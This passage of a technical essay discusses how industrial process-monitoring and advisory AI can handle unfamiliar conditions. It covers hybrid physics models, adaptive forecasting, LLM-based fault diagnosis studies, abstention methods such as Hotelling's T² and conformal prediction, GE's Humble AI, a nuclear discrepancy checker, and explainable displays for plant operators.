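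Critics object that a simulator contains only the faults its designers imagined. At Augusta, a simulator based on the plant's inadequate hazard analyses would probably have left out the foam that blocked the vent line. The 13 scenarios in Alhazmi's main test contain no sensor faults, so a model trained on them would have no example of a misleading level reading like the one at Texas City. Supporters can reply that after an accident anywhere in the industry, engineers can add its mechanism to their simulators and retrain their models, whereas few operators will ever experience that accident.

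A simulator can also be wrong about the faults it contains. Engineers check it against records of normal operation, so its behaviour in a severe upset is an extrapolation. How far they can trust that extrapolation depends on how much of the simulator is based on physical laws.

### Physical equations with learned corrections

A hybrid model uses physical equations for the part of the process that engineers understand and a learned correction for the rest. The equations, such as mass and energy balances, hold in any operating condition. Engineers compare the equations' prediction for each past record with the measurement and fit a model to the difference or the ratio. In use, the program applies that correction to the equations' prediction.

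Suppose a heater supplies 420 kilowatts to a stream of water flowing at F kilograms per second. Warming a kilogram of water by 1 °C takes 4.2 kilojoules, so without losses the temperature rises by

420 / (4.2 × F) = 100 / F.

In this invented plant, 5 percent of the heat escapes. At flows of 8, 10 and 12 kilograms per second, the recorded temperature rises are 11.9, 9.5 and 7.9 °C. Each is 0.95 times the calculated value, so the learned correction factor is 0.95. If the flow during a start-up is 2 kilograms per second, the hybrid model predicts a rise of 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 °C. A straight line through the three records predicts 17.7 °C, almost 30 degrees too low.

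The correction comes from normal operation and may not hold in other conditions. If 15 percent of the heat escapes at the higher temperature, the true rise is 42.5 °C, so the hybrid prediction is 5 °C too high but still far better than the straight line. If half the heating elements have failed, the true rise is below 24 °C, but the hybrid model still predicts 47.5 °C. The energy balance remains true, but the model still uses a heater output of 420 kilowatts, which the heater no longer supplies.

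Physics can also help with diagnosis, because it connects causes to symptoms without past examples. If the temperature rise halves while the flow stays the same, an energy balance points to lost heat even in a plant where no heater has ever failed. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) uses a physics-based diagnostic model to derive the causal links between possible faults and their symptoms. Engineers still have to decide which faults are possible. Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024) write in *FaultExplainer* that physical models in general require extensive expert knowledge and may not adapt well when the process changes.

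### Forecasting electricity in the 2020 lockdown

An adaptive model learns during the event. Each time an outcome arrives, the program compares it with the prediction and adjusts the model. The French lockdown of March 2020 was a severe test of this method on real data. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), by three researchers at EDF, France's main electricity provider, describes the test in detail.

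EDF's standard type of model forecasts demand by adding up separate effects, such as temperature, the day of the week, the time of year and recent demand. The researchers trained one on data from January 2012 to August 2019, with a separate version for each half-hour of the day. Up to mid-March 2020, its forecasts were off by 1.39 percent on average. Then businesses closed, people stayed at home, and every day's demand began to look like a Saturday's. The model kept forecasting too much demand, and its average error rose to 4.83 percent over the next month. In practice, experts had to correct such forecasts by hand.

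The researchers' main remedy was a Kalman filter, a method for updating an estimate as new observations arrive. Theirs adjusted a multiplier for each effect in the standard model. A simplified version has a single multiplier, which starts at 1. Suppose the standard forecast is 50 gigawatts (GW) and actual demand is 45 GW, or 10 percent less. The filter treats a share w of that gap as a real change and the rest as noise:

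w = U² / (U² + N²)

N is the usual size of the noise, and U is the uncertainty that the multiplier adds to the forecast. If N is 1 GW and U is a third of a gigawatt, w is 0.1 and the multiplier falls only to 0.99. If engineers raise U to 2 GW, w is 0.8 and the multiplier falls to 0.92. The next time the standard forecast is 50 GW, the corrected forecast will be 46 GW instead of 49.5 GW.

Obst and colleagues raised the uncertainty in this way on the day the lockdown began, which they call a break. They also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the old model and adjusts all its coefficients to the new data. The table gives the average percentage error of some of their methods.

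| Method | 1 Sept. 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter without a break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with a break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

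In the first month, the filter with a break removed about 61 percent of the increase in the standard model's error. In the second period, it removed about 87 percent, and the weighted combination removed 94 percent. These results are good evidence that a model can recover from a large change without new kinds of input. The errors would have been somewhat larger in real use, because the researchers used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

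The break matters for industrial plants because the researchers set its date by hand. Without the break, the filter removed only about a third of the extra error in the first month. Governments announce lockdowns, but plant operators get no such notice of a blocked pipe or a failing pump. They could still tell the program about planned events, such as a restart or a new catalyst.

Adaptation was also weakest at the start, so the researchers borrowed data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On 16 and 17 March, the model adjusted with Italian data had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, against 3,005 for the standard model. But Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the Italian adjustment did almost twice as badly as no adjustment. A company could similarly use data from one plant to adjust the model at a sister plant, with the same risk once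 the plants diverge.

Human knowledge also helped. The researchers added a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. It was poor by itself, with an error of 6.09 percent in the first month, but it was too low where the other forecasts were too high, so including it cut the combined forecast's error that month from 3.01 to 2.54 percent.

### Adaptation in industrial equipment

A grid operator soon learns the true demand, but a plant may wait hours for a laboratory result. In arc welding, inspectors have to cut through a weld to judge its quality. In *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction*, Hahn, Voets and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of these tests with a model that predicts from current and voltage whether a weld is satisfactory. They trained it on one welding configuration, then simulated 53 successive batches that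 gradually introduced new settings and another type of joint.

Without updates, the model became steadily worse. Updating it after every batch kept up with the changes but required new labels each time. In a third trial, the program updated the model only when a detector flagged a batch as unfamiliar, and mixed old examples with the new ones so that the model would not lose its earlier accuracy. The program made 17 updates instead of 53, which reduced the need for labels by 67.9 percent. After the twentieth batch, this model performed about as well as the one with constant updates, but its predictions got worse between the tenth and fifteenth batches, while the first shifts were under way.

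A chemical plant cannot produce dangerous faults on demand for training data, the way a workshop can make extra welds and cut them up. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a study of industrial fault diagnosis, notes that a change in operating conditions may require retraining on labelled faults from the new conditions, and that such data are hard to obtain.

Some methods don't use labels. *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) starts with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs and then tries to reconstruct them. The autoencoder trains only on healthy operation, so a large gap between a reading and its reconstruction suggests a fault. A new but healthy operating condition can also widen the gap and set off false alarms. Test-time adaptation can reduce these alarms by adjusting the model to the latest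 batch of data while it is in use. But if the batch contains a fault, the model may adjust to the fault as if it were normal, which shrinks the gap and leaves the operator without an alarm.

Sun and Fink tested fault detection on an industrial-scale rig that carries mixtures of air and water. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings that the program catches, and has a maximum of 1. For gradual air leaks, a model without adaptation scored 0.62, while a standard adaptation method that recalculates the network's internal averages from each batch of data scored 0.36.

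Sun and Fink's own method scored 0.76. It leaves the autoencoder unchanged and adds a small network that receives only control variables, such as the flows of air and water into the rig. The network predicts how normal readings should shift when the flows change. A pressure change that the flows do not explain still leaves a gap between the expected and actual readings, so it counts as a possible fault. When a fault diverted the flow, the method scored 0.69, compared with 0.11 without adaptation.

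That design assumes that the control variables reflect what operators and controllers intend, but they do not always do so. In a second dataset, from Cranfield University's three-phase flow facility, Sun and Fink also treat the measured water flow as a control variable. *S2S-FDD* (Li and Zhao, 2026) describes a case from the same facility in which a blocked water line made that flow fall to zero. The adaptive method still scored higher on water-line blockages than the unadapted model, at 0.76 against 0.67. In a plant under feedback control, though, many flows and valve positions respond to faults, so engineers would have to choose the control variables carefully.

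The objection that adaptation comes too late is strongest for fast events. The French model had a separate version for each half-hour of the day, so each version received only one new observation a day, or about 30 in the first month. A plant's temperature and pressure sensors can supply 30 readings in minutes, but successive readings contain much of the same information. Adaptation suits a change of feedstock that lasts for weeks much better than a pressure rise that gives the operator ten minutes to respond.

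### Language models above specialist tools

Developers train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, on an enormous range of text. A fault that is missing from one plant's records may still appear in textbooks, manuals or reports from other plants. Engineers can therefore keep the specialist tools that process the signals and add an LLM. Software gives the LLM a summary of the measurements, relevant documents and any diagnosis from a specialist tool, and the LLM uses them to produce a diagnosis or a recommendation.

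Li and Zhao's system needs only 500 samples of normal operation and no examples of faults. It reconstructs each new reading from a set of typical normal ones, and an LLM describes the deviations in words. The LLM then compares these descriptions with documents about known faults and can request data from more sensors before it answers. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, diagnosed 10 of 13 cases correctly, while LLMs without special training in reasoning diagnosed only three or four. The researchers call this zero-shot diagnosis because the system learned from no fault data, but the prompt described the known faults. They also left out one type of fault because some of its signals did not behave quite like the leak it was supposed to imitate. An operator would face the same difficulty with a real fault that differs from its description in the manual.

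Khan and colleagues came closer to testing LLMs on new faults by removing the list of causes. In their study of the Tennessee Eastman process, a statistical monitor detected 11 of 15 faults and passed the six most affected variables to an LLM. Without the list, GPT-4o and o1-preview each made three suggestions per fault, which included a cause related to the true one for 8 of the 11 faults. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But researchers have written about these faults since 1993, so the models' training text could have included descriptions of them.

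The wrong answers could be persuasive. In the part of the study that did include a list, o1-preview attributed a disturbance in feed temperature to a slow change in reaction rates. Its explanation accounted for all six changes in the data and made sense as chemical engineering, but the monitor had not selected the variables that would have pointed to the real cause.

An LLM also does not necessarily improve on the specialist tool whose output it uses. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven LLMs 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Each LLM first made a diagnosis from a numerical summary of 52 variables. It then repeated the task with no new information, which showed how often its answer changed by chance. Finally, it received the same summary along with a diagnosis from a specialist model, a logistic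 regression trained on other simulated runs.

On average, the LLMs were right 64.67 percent of the time unaided and 77.43 percent with the specialist's advice. The specialist alone scored 83.33 percent, so adding an LLM lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 12.0. Choosing the right source whenever at least one was correct would have given 92.76 percent, because each was right in some cases that the other got wrong. That potential gain partly reflects the design, since Kim picked a specialist that made enough mistakes to study.

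Most of the loss came from the LLMs not using correct advice. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the unaided LLM was wrong, and the final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. In the 99 cases where only the LLM had been right, it switched to a wrong answer 15 times. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted none of the specialist's corrections. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted almost all of them, but it also gave up three-quarters of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Explicitly instructing the LLMs to weigh the two sources did not help, with accuracy at 76.1 percent.

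Every fault in Kim's experiment was listed in the prompt, and the specialist had trained on simulated runs of the same faults. The experiment therefore shows how well LLMs combine two sources of evidence about known faults, but it does not test new events. Alhazmi's LLMs also chose from a fixed list of 12 diagnoses. The main model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 episodes and its last was right in 26, so an operator who acted on the first would usually have acted on a wrong diagnosis.

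Results also depend on the software around the LLM. In *OperAItor* (2026), LLM agents chose actions in 20 fault scenarios on a simulated chemical plant. One model's actions ended with the plant stopped in 13 scenarios when they weren't checked, 15 when an LLM judged them and 12 when they were checked in a simulator. Under the study's second protocol, which used a structured set of checks, the best result was five stops.

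Broad knowledge may not be enough to tell a process upset from a faulty instrument. In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) asked LLMs whether an unusual reading came from the process, the instrument or corrupted data. When the LLMs had the same evidence as a set of conventional detectors, they were right in 47 to 59 percent of incidents, while the detectors were right in 90.0 percent. When the LLMs had only the raw readings, they were right in 5 to 41 percent. Klymenko therefore leaves the decision to the detectors and uses the LLM only to explain it.

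*DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests what happens when events depart from the manual, though in maintenance conversations rather than a running plant. The LLMs received the complete troubleshooting procedure, and simulated users then raised matters it did not cover. Models restricted to documented steps still failed by choosing real steps that did not suit the situation. An operator who checked that advice against the manual would find the step there.

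## The case for withholding advice in unfamiliar conditions

Some event will eventually fall outside a model's training data, no matter how many start-ups and faults engineers add, because plant records cover only past events and simulators only those their designers thought of. Supporters of abstention conclude that a recommendation system should check whether present conditions resemble its training data, and give no advice when they don't.

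Detecting that a plant is in an unusual state takes much less information than diagnosing a fault. A model can identify a new fault only if it has examples of the fault or a correct account of its physics. Detection needs only a good description of the plant's usual states, and the data historian holds years of records of those. A program can therefore use these records to detect a start-up, even if they are a poor guide to how the plant behaves during one.

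Withholding advice also makes the operator's task easier. The operator sees that the advice has stopped and knows the decision is now theirs, rather than having to find an error in advice that looks normal.

### Distance from normal operation

Ordinary alarms compare each measurement with its own limits, so they miss readings that are individually normal but unusual in combination. Since the 1990s, process engineers have used multivariate monitoring to catch these cases.

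A plant's feed rate and steam flow might usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Engineers standardise both, so that a value of 2 means two standard deviations above average. Both are high at the point (2, 2), while at (2, −2) the feed rate is high and the steam flow is low. Each reading alone is equally ordinary at both points.

Hotelling's T², named after the statistician Harold Hotelling, measures the distance from the centre of the normal data and allows for correlation. For two standardised variables a and b with correlation r,

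T² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²).

This gives 0.8 / 0.19 = 4.2 for (2, 2) and 15.2 / 0.19 = 80 for (2, −2). If the normal data follow a bell curve, 99 percent of them have a T² below 9.2. The first point is within that limit, while the second point's T² is almost nine times the limit. If the two variables were uncorrelated, both points would have a T² of 8 and pass.

This calculation becomes unstable with hundreds of signals, many of them near-duplicates. Engineers therefore use principal component analysis, which replaces the signals with a few combinations that account for most of the variation. In the example, a single component, the line a = b, accounts for 95 percent of the variation. The squared prediction error (SPE) is the squared distance from a reading to the nearest point on that line, or (a − b)² / 2. The SPE is 0 for (2, 2) and 8 for (2, −2), and the 99 percent limit is about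 0.7.

The monitor needs both measures. When engineers keep only one component, T² measures distance along the line and is 0 for (2, −2), so only SPE detects the mismatch between feed and steam. At (4, 4), SPE is 0 but T² is 16.8, perhaps because the plant is running faster than it ever has. The program should abstain if either measure exceeds its limit.

The result depends on which data the engineers treat as normal. If a plant spends half its time at a flow of 100 and half at 60, the centre of the data is 80. A flow of 80 then gets a T² of 0, although the plant has never run at that flow. Such a plant needs a separate model for each operating mode. A 99 percent limit rejects 1 percent of normal readings, or about 14 a day at one reading a minute, so designers often require several high readings in a row before the system withholds advice.

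### Disagreement among models

T² and SPE use only the model's inputs. Engineers can also compare the predictions of several neural networks trained on the same records from different random starting values. Training pulls the networks towards the same answer in conditions with many records, but their answers tend to spread out where few or no records constrain them.

Suppose three networks predict temperatures of 609, 610 and 611 °C in normal production. The average is 610 °C and the standard deviation is 0.8 °C. In an unfamiliar upset they predict 580, 610 and 640 °C. The average is still 610 °C, so an operator who saw only the average would notice no difference, but the standard deviation is now 24.5 °C. A program that limits the standard deviation to 5 °C would show the first average and withhold the second.

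Models of the same kind can also give similar wrong answers. In the earlier yield example, ten straight lines fitted to different samples of the plant's records would all predict a yield near 52 at x = 8, where the true yield is 16. Adding a different kind of model, such as a quadratic, could expose the error. But a different kind of model would not help if a failed sensor fed every model the same wrong number, as the level transmitter at Texas City would have done.

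### Unknown faults and conformal prediction

A fault classifier can abstain if its list of answers includes "unknown fault". Softmax percentages are a poor basis for that answer because they can be high even when no listed fault fits. MacGregor and Cinar's design avoids this problem by using a separate statistical model for each fault. Engineers can give each model its own T² and SPE limits, and if a reading falls outside every model's limits, the screen shows "unknown fault".

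These limits are partly a matter of judgement, but conformal prediction calculates them with a guarantee. Engineers measure the size of the model's error on each of a set of records it was not trained on. If they have 99 errors and want a range that contains the true value 90 percent of the time, they sort the errors and take the 90th smallest. If that error is 1.5 °C, the program shows every prediction as a range of 1.5 °C either way. When the next case comes from the same conditions as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than 1.5 °C. This holds even for a bad model, though its range will be wide. Some versions vary the width from case to case, so the program can abstain when the range is too wide to act on.

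In fault diagnosis, the method tests each fault on the list. Suppose a reading fits pump wear worse than all 99 set-aside cases of pump wear did. If the fault really were pump wear, the chance of that would be 1 in 100, so a program with a 5 percent cut-off removes pump wear from the list. If it removes every fault, it shows "unknown fault". When the true fault is on the list, the program will remove it at most 5 percent of the time. But the program isn't guaranteed to show a new fault as unknown, because the new fault may look enough like a listed one that the listed one isn't removed.

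The guarantee assumes that the set-aside cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. A sudden event breaks this assumption, because all the set-aside cases come from before the change and the new one comes from after it. In the yield example, a range of 0.67 on either side of the straight line would have covered every record, but at x = 8 it would run from 51.0 to 52.3. The operator would see a narrow range that appears to be backed by a guarantee but is more than 35 units from the actual yield.

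Even without a sudden change, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. If exceptional hours make up 1 percent of the total, a range that missed in all of them could still reach 90 percent overall by containing the true value in 91 percent of the rest. Adaptive versions widen the range only after a series of misses.

### GE's Humble AI

GE Research put abstention into practice under the name Humble AI. Its head of software, Colin Parris, described the idea in *Judgment Call*, an article on GE's own website (Guterl, 2019). Engineers define a region of competency for the AI, such as a range of temperatures and pressures. When conditions leave that region, the equipment goes back to an older algorithm that is more predictable but performs somewhat less well.

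GE tested this approach on a two-turbine wind farm, where the AI adjusted the blades, and on gas turbines, where it controlled the nozzles that mix air and gas. Energy output rose by 1 or 2 percent. That gain shows the AI was useful in familiar conditions, but it does not measure how well the system recognised unfamiliar ones. In both pilots the AI controlled the equipment directly, so the switch to the older algorithm did not depend on an operator.

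Separate ranges for temperature and pressure would have the same weakness as separate alarm limits, since they would accept the point (2, −2). Virani, Iyer and Yang (2019), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, developed a finer test for classifiers as part of the Humble AI programme. Suppose a neural network's answer is pump wear. The program searches the training data for cases within a fixed distance of the new one. It usually does so at two or more stages of the network's calculation, for example in the raw measurements and in a later layer. It then attaches one of three labels to the answer:

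| Training cases nearby | Label |
|---|---|
| All are pump wear | "I know" |
| Some are pump wear and some are other faults | "I may know" |
| None at one of the stages, or none that are pump wear | "I don't know" |

The fixed distance is important because a search for the five nearest cases always finds five, however remote they are. A very small distance makes every answer "I don't know", and a very large one makes every answer "I may know". Virani and colleagues chose the distance that gave the most "I know" answers on a separate set of data.

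The researchers tested the method on six datasets, including one on the stability of an electricity grid. The network was right in 93.7 percent of ordinary test cases. The program labelled 61.5 percent of the answers "I know", and 99.2 percent of those were right. They then added so much random noise that the inputs were close to meaningless. A program that relied on softmax percentages still accepted 93.3 percent of the answers, and fewer than half of those were right. The neighbour search accepted 0.1 percent of the answers.

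The method withheld or qualified many good answers. In the ordinary grid cases, 85 percent of the answers without an "I know" label were also correct, and these made up about a third of all cases. The method was less successful with traffic-sign images that the researchers had altered to deceive the network. It accepted 14 percent of those, and almost all the accepted answers were wrong. Virani and colleagues consider the choice of distance measure their most serious unsolved problem, because two sets of measurements can be numerically close and still mean different things. In a plant, a small change in one pressure may matter more than a large change in several temperatures.

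The published classifier only labels its answers, and the switch to an older algorithm is part of GE's wider programme. Kover (2019), in *Humble AI Takes A Curious Turn*, reported that putting a turbine into safe mode can reduce its output. GE therefore added software that looks for the missing information behind a loss of confidence, such as extreme cold or heavy snow, so that engineers can improve the model with simulations. GE also patented a version with a "competence module" that checks whether the next input falls in a region where the model is competent (Virani and Srivastav, 2021). In Control Engineering, Virani applies the idea to advice. Outside its region of competence, the system passes the decision to the operator or falls back to another safe mode. Engineers can later use the new data to extend that region.

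### A discrepancy checker for a nuclear reactor

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) advises the operators of advanced nuclear reactors. After an operator follows its advice, its discrepancy checker compares the reactor's behavior with what the system predicted. Unlike T² and SPE, the checker can therefore detect a change in how the plant responds even when every input looks familiar.

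*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of NAMAC on a simulation of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In the simulation, one of the two main pumps slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. NAMAC used the temperature of the sodium to estimate the peak temperature inside the fuel, which no sensor measures. It then predicted the highest temperature the fuel would reach at each possible speed of the other pump, and recommended the speed with the largest safety margin.

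Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC advised immediately raising the second pump to its maximum and predicted a peak fuel temperature of 664.1 °C. The simulated fuel reached 655.5 °C, below the limit of 685 °C. Without any action, it would have reached 698.8 °C.

This fault was in the training data. When the pump slowed faster than in training, NAMAC classified a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. Lin and colleagues had switched the discrepancy checker off for that test, so the result shows that a checker is needed, but not that theirs works. When the checker is on, a scram (a rapid shutdown of the reactor) follows if the predicted and estimated fuel temperatures differ by more than a set limit.

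A year later, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021) published an improved version in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*. It compared core power and fuel temperature with the predictions and set the limit on each gap at 10 percent of the starting value. In a familiar fault, the gaps were below 1 percent. A gap exceeded the limit in three of 46 pump faults of varying speed and severity. All three were sudden, complete pump failures.

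The researchers chose 10 percent only for demonstration, and it would be too loose for real use. The fuel normally runs at about 600 °C, so the temperature could stay 59 °C above the prediction without causing a scram. If NAMAC predicted a peak of 640 °C, the fuel could reach 699 °C, well over the safety limit. The check could also come too late. The demonstration made its first check 90 seconds after the fault began, but in the 2020 scenario the fuel would have peaked in less than a minute if nobody had acted.

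The checker is also weak because no sensor measures the fuel temperature. It has to compare one network's prediction with another network's estimate, and both may be unreliable in the same event. *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) addresses this by measuring how uncertain the estimating network is. One method uses disagreement among ten networks, and another repeats the estimate with random parts of a single network switched off. In some simulated accidents, the estimates were accurate at first because the accident began like those in training. The uncertainty grew only later, when the second pump's response differed from the training examples. A system like this could therefore give good advice early in an event and have to withdraw it minutes later.

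Wang and colleagues first set the limit so that 99 percent of the training data fell below it. That worked for a simple network but not for a more complex one, so they tuned the limit on simulated accidents outside the training data. They counted trusting a bad estimate as three times as bad as rejecting a good one. A plant could tune its limits in the same way, but only with events its engineers had thought of. Wang, Lin and Dinh (2024) later combined evidence about several of NAMAC's models into one assessment of how far to trust the system.

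*Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (2024) applies the same kind of check to simpler equipment, a simulated incubator whose lid opens unexpectedly. The ordinary controller keeps trying to reach its target temperature. The checker detects within a few control cycles that the incubator no longer behaves like its model, and turns off the heater. A safe response was easy to choose here, but many process units have no equivalent of turning off the heater, because stopping one unit disturbs its neighbours.

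### What the operator should see

When the system withholds advice, the panel should show that it is doing so, because an operator could take a blank panel to mean that no action is needed or that the software has crashed. A predictor of upsets is especially easy to misread, since "no warning" and "not monitoring" look the same unless the display distinguishes them. A soft sensor that keeps showing its last estimate is worse, because the operator could mistake the frozen number for a steady process.

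A useful notice would state that advice has stopped, which variables are responsible, which setpoint is still active and how to proceed. It might read, "Feed advice stopped at 14:07. Steam flow is low for this feed rate. The last recommended setpoint, 82 tonnes an hour, is still active. Set the feed by the written procedure." The third sentence is easy to forget but necessary, because withdrawing a recommendation does not undo a setpoint the operator has already accepted.

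The monitoring statistics can help identify the responsible variables, but only roughly. Suppose three temperatures normally move together but now read 2, 2 and −1 in standardised units. The closest normal pattern is 1, 1, 1, so the differences are 1, 1 and −2 and the SPE is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The third temperature accounts for two-thirds of the SPE, and each of the others accounts for a sixth, even if they are correct and the third sensor has failed. With only two variables, as in the feed and steam example, the shares are equal and the operator cannot tell which variable is at fault. The notice should therefore describe these variables as unusual rather than as the cause. *Digital Twins for Health Monitoring to Support Advanced Control* (2025), a set of slides from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends that such systems be able to distinguish sensor faults from component faults and give operators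 diagnoses with explanations.

Advice also should not switch on and off repeatedly when a statistic hovers around its limit. Designers can prevent this with a stricter condition for resuming. For example, the program might stop advising when T² passes 9.2 and resume only after T² has stayed below 6 for ten minutes. *Digital Twin AI* (2026), a survey, describes schemes in which people can intervene once uncertainty or risk passes a threshold fixed in advance. Operators should learn these rules before an event so that they may be able to anticipate the handover.

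### Losing advice when it is most needed

Critics object that abstention withholds advice during the events when a plant most wants it. Experienced operators need little advice during steady production, so if the system abstains whenever something rare happens, the plant has paid for help with only the easy part of the job.

Whether silence is better depends on how often the advice would be right and on how well the operator would do alone. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, B the benefit of right advice compared with the operator's own decision, and H the extra harm from wrong advice. Showing the advice pays on average if

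p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H).

If wrong advice does four times as much harm as right advice does good, advice is worth showing only if it is right more than 80 percent of the time. The model in the earlier example was right in 40 percent of exceptional hours, so in that case it should withhold its advice. But wrong advice adds little harm when the fault is so rare that an unaided operator would probably choose badly anyway. If the harm is only a quarter of the benefit, advice that is right more than 20 percent of the time is worth showing, and the same model should show its advice.

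The objection is therefore serious for the rarest faults. However, engineers can use a simulator to estimate p only for faults they have imagined. Nobody knows p for an event unlike any on record, and it could be 40 percent or zero. Supporters of abstention argue that a plant handling dangerous materials should not rely on an unknown number.

A program that withholds a recommended setpoint can still rule out some faults, as Virani suggests, or show checks that don't depend on the training data, such as a comparison of the flows into and out of a tower. The notice that it is withholding advice can also be useful, because a plant that has left its normal pattern may have a fault that has not yet set off an alarm.

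A company can combine abstention with wider training. Tamang and colleagues argue that models should do both, adapting to some shifts and rejecting inputs they cannot handle. In Hahn and colleagues' welding study, the detector that flagged unfamiliar batches was also used to determine when to retrain. Engineers can use each abstention to decide where to get the next training data.

However, developers can easily make a product look accurate by having it withhold advice in every hard case. Buyers should therefore ask how often the system gives advice and how often that advice is right, with separate figures for start-ups and upsets. A system whose advice is right 99 percent of the time would still not help operators during start-ups if it gave no advice then.

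## The case for advice that operators can question

Wider training and abstention both rely on the software to give the right advice or detect that it can't, and neither will always succeed. Some researchers therefore study how the operator and the software work together. They think a model's mistake does the most harm when the operator can't see what the advice depends on and has no quick way to change it.

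Operators often know things that are missing from the model's data. A technician may have told them about a new valve, or they may have seen that rain has soaked the raw material. In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, a field operator points out that an engine can make strange noises that nobody in the control room can hear. Software that gives only an answer makes no use of such knowledge. If operators can see which readings the answer depends on, correct one of them and ask again, they may reach a solution that neither they nor the software would have found alone.

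### Wrong, strong and silent

Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2024) make the general case in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, an article in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They start from a 1950 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about "literal-minded" machines, which act correctly for the world in their model but cannot detect when the real world is different. The steam adviser described earlier did this when it recommended more steam for an overheated product, which would have been the right response if steam cooled the product.

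Dekker and Woods call automation strong when it has the authority to act, and silent when it gives people little information about what it is doing. They propose testing it for observability and redirectability. Observability is how easily a supervisor can answer "What is it doing now?" and "What will it do next?" Redirectability is how easily the supervisor can stop the system or make it do something else without taking over everything by hand. They add that full manual control becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as automation takes on more of the work.

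The main example is the Boeing 737 MAX. A program called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it appeared to be pitching up too far, but it relied on a single sensor. In 2018 and 2019, false readings led it to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS could stop after 10 seconds, but it started again 5 seconds later if the false reading persisted. The first crew did not know that MCAS existed, because the manuals and training did not name it. The second crew had a procedure for turning a trim wheel by hand, but at that speed the forces on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Their only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

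Dekker and Woods object to treating each accident as a separate engineering fault, because automated systems keep meeting situations that their models do not match. They want companies to list the resulting misbehaviour as a main failure mode in their risk analyses, and to design the means of supervision along with the controller. Some analysts instead see the accidents as a basic design failure that a second sensor would have prevented, and Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods existed for making the sensor input more reliable.

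An industrial adviser has much less authority than MCAS, because the operator can question its advice before accepting it. But the advice can still be wrong, and the software can still be silent about its reasons. The two tests carry over roughly as follows:

| Operator's question | What the adviser should provide |
|---|---|
| What is it doing? | The goal of the advice and the readings it depends on |
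| What next? | The expected response of the plant, and when it should appear |
| How do I make it do something else? | A way to exclude a reading, add a limit or change the goal, then recalculate |
| How do I stop it? | A way to withdraw a setpoint that the operator has already accepted |

The second row lets the operator check the advice after accepting it. If the screen predicts that a temperature will start to fall within five minutes and it is still rising after eight minutes, the operator has a reason to reverse the change. The third row matters when the operator rejects the advice. If the software then repeats the same recommendation every few minutes, a busy operator may eventually give in.

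### Explanations under time pressure

Kotriwala and colleagues at ABB note that process plant operators have been known to lose confidence in model-predictive control, which uses a model to plan control moves in advance, and to switch it off. They expect operators to respond the same way to unexplained machine learning. An explanation has to help the operator judge whether the output is correct and choose what to do about it.

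Operators must often work quickly, so Kotriwala and colleagues favour local explanations, which cover one prediction instead of the whole model. They also distinguish the time a computer needs to produce an explanation from the time a person needs to understand it. In 2021 they knew of only one paper on explainable AI that had measured how long people needed. They presented their views as theses that still needed testing.

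### Three explanations of one alarm

Dix and colleagues built a dashboard for Boxberg, a large coal-fired power plant in eastern Germany. Its model is an autoencoder, like Sun and Fink's, and compares each reading with the value it would expect in normal operation. An invented alarm on a coal mill, which grinds coal to powder for the boiler, shows how the explanations work:

| Signal | Reading | Expected | Gap in standard deviations | Share of score |
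|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure drop across mill | 5.2 kPa | 4.0 kPa | 4 | 64% |
| Motor current | 66 A | 60 A | 2 | 16% |
| Outlet temperature | 88 °C | 94 °C | −2 | 16% |
| Coal feed | 51 t/h | 50 t/h | 1 | 4% |

The anomaly score is the sum of the squared gaps, 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25, which is above the alarm limit of 12. Feature attribution divides the score among the signals, as shown in the last column. This split suggests the operator should check the pressure drop first.

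A search for similar past cases compares the four gaps, here (4, 2, −2, 1), with those from earlier events. If a clogged mill once produced (4, 2, −1, 1) and wet coal once produced (1, 2, −4, 1), the distance from the present case is 1 for the clogged mill and 3.6 for the wet coal, so the program shows the clogged mill. This is most useful if someone recorded the cause and the fix at the time.

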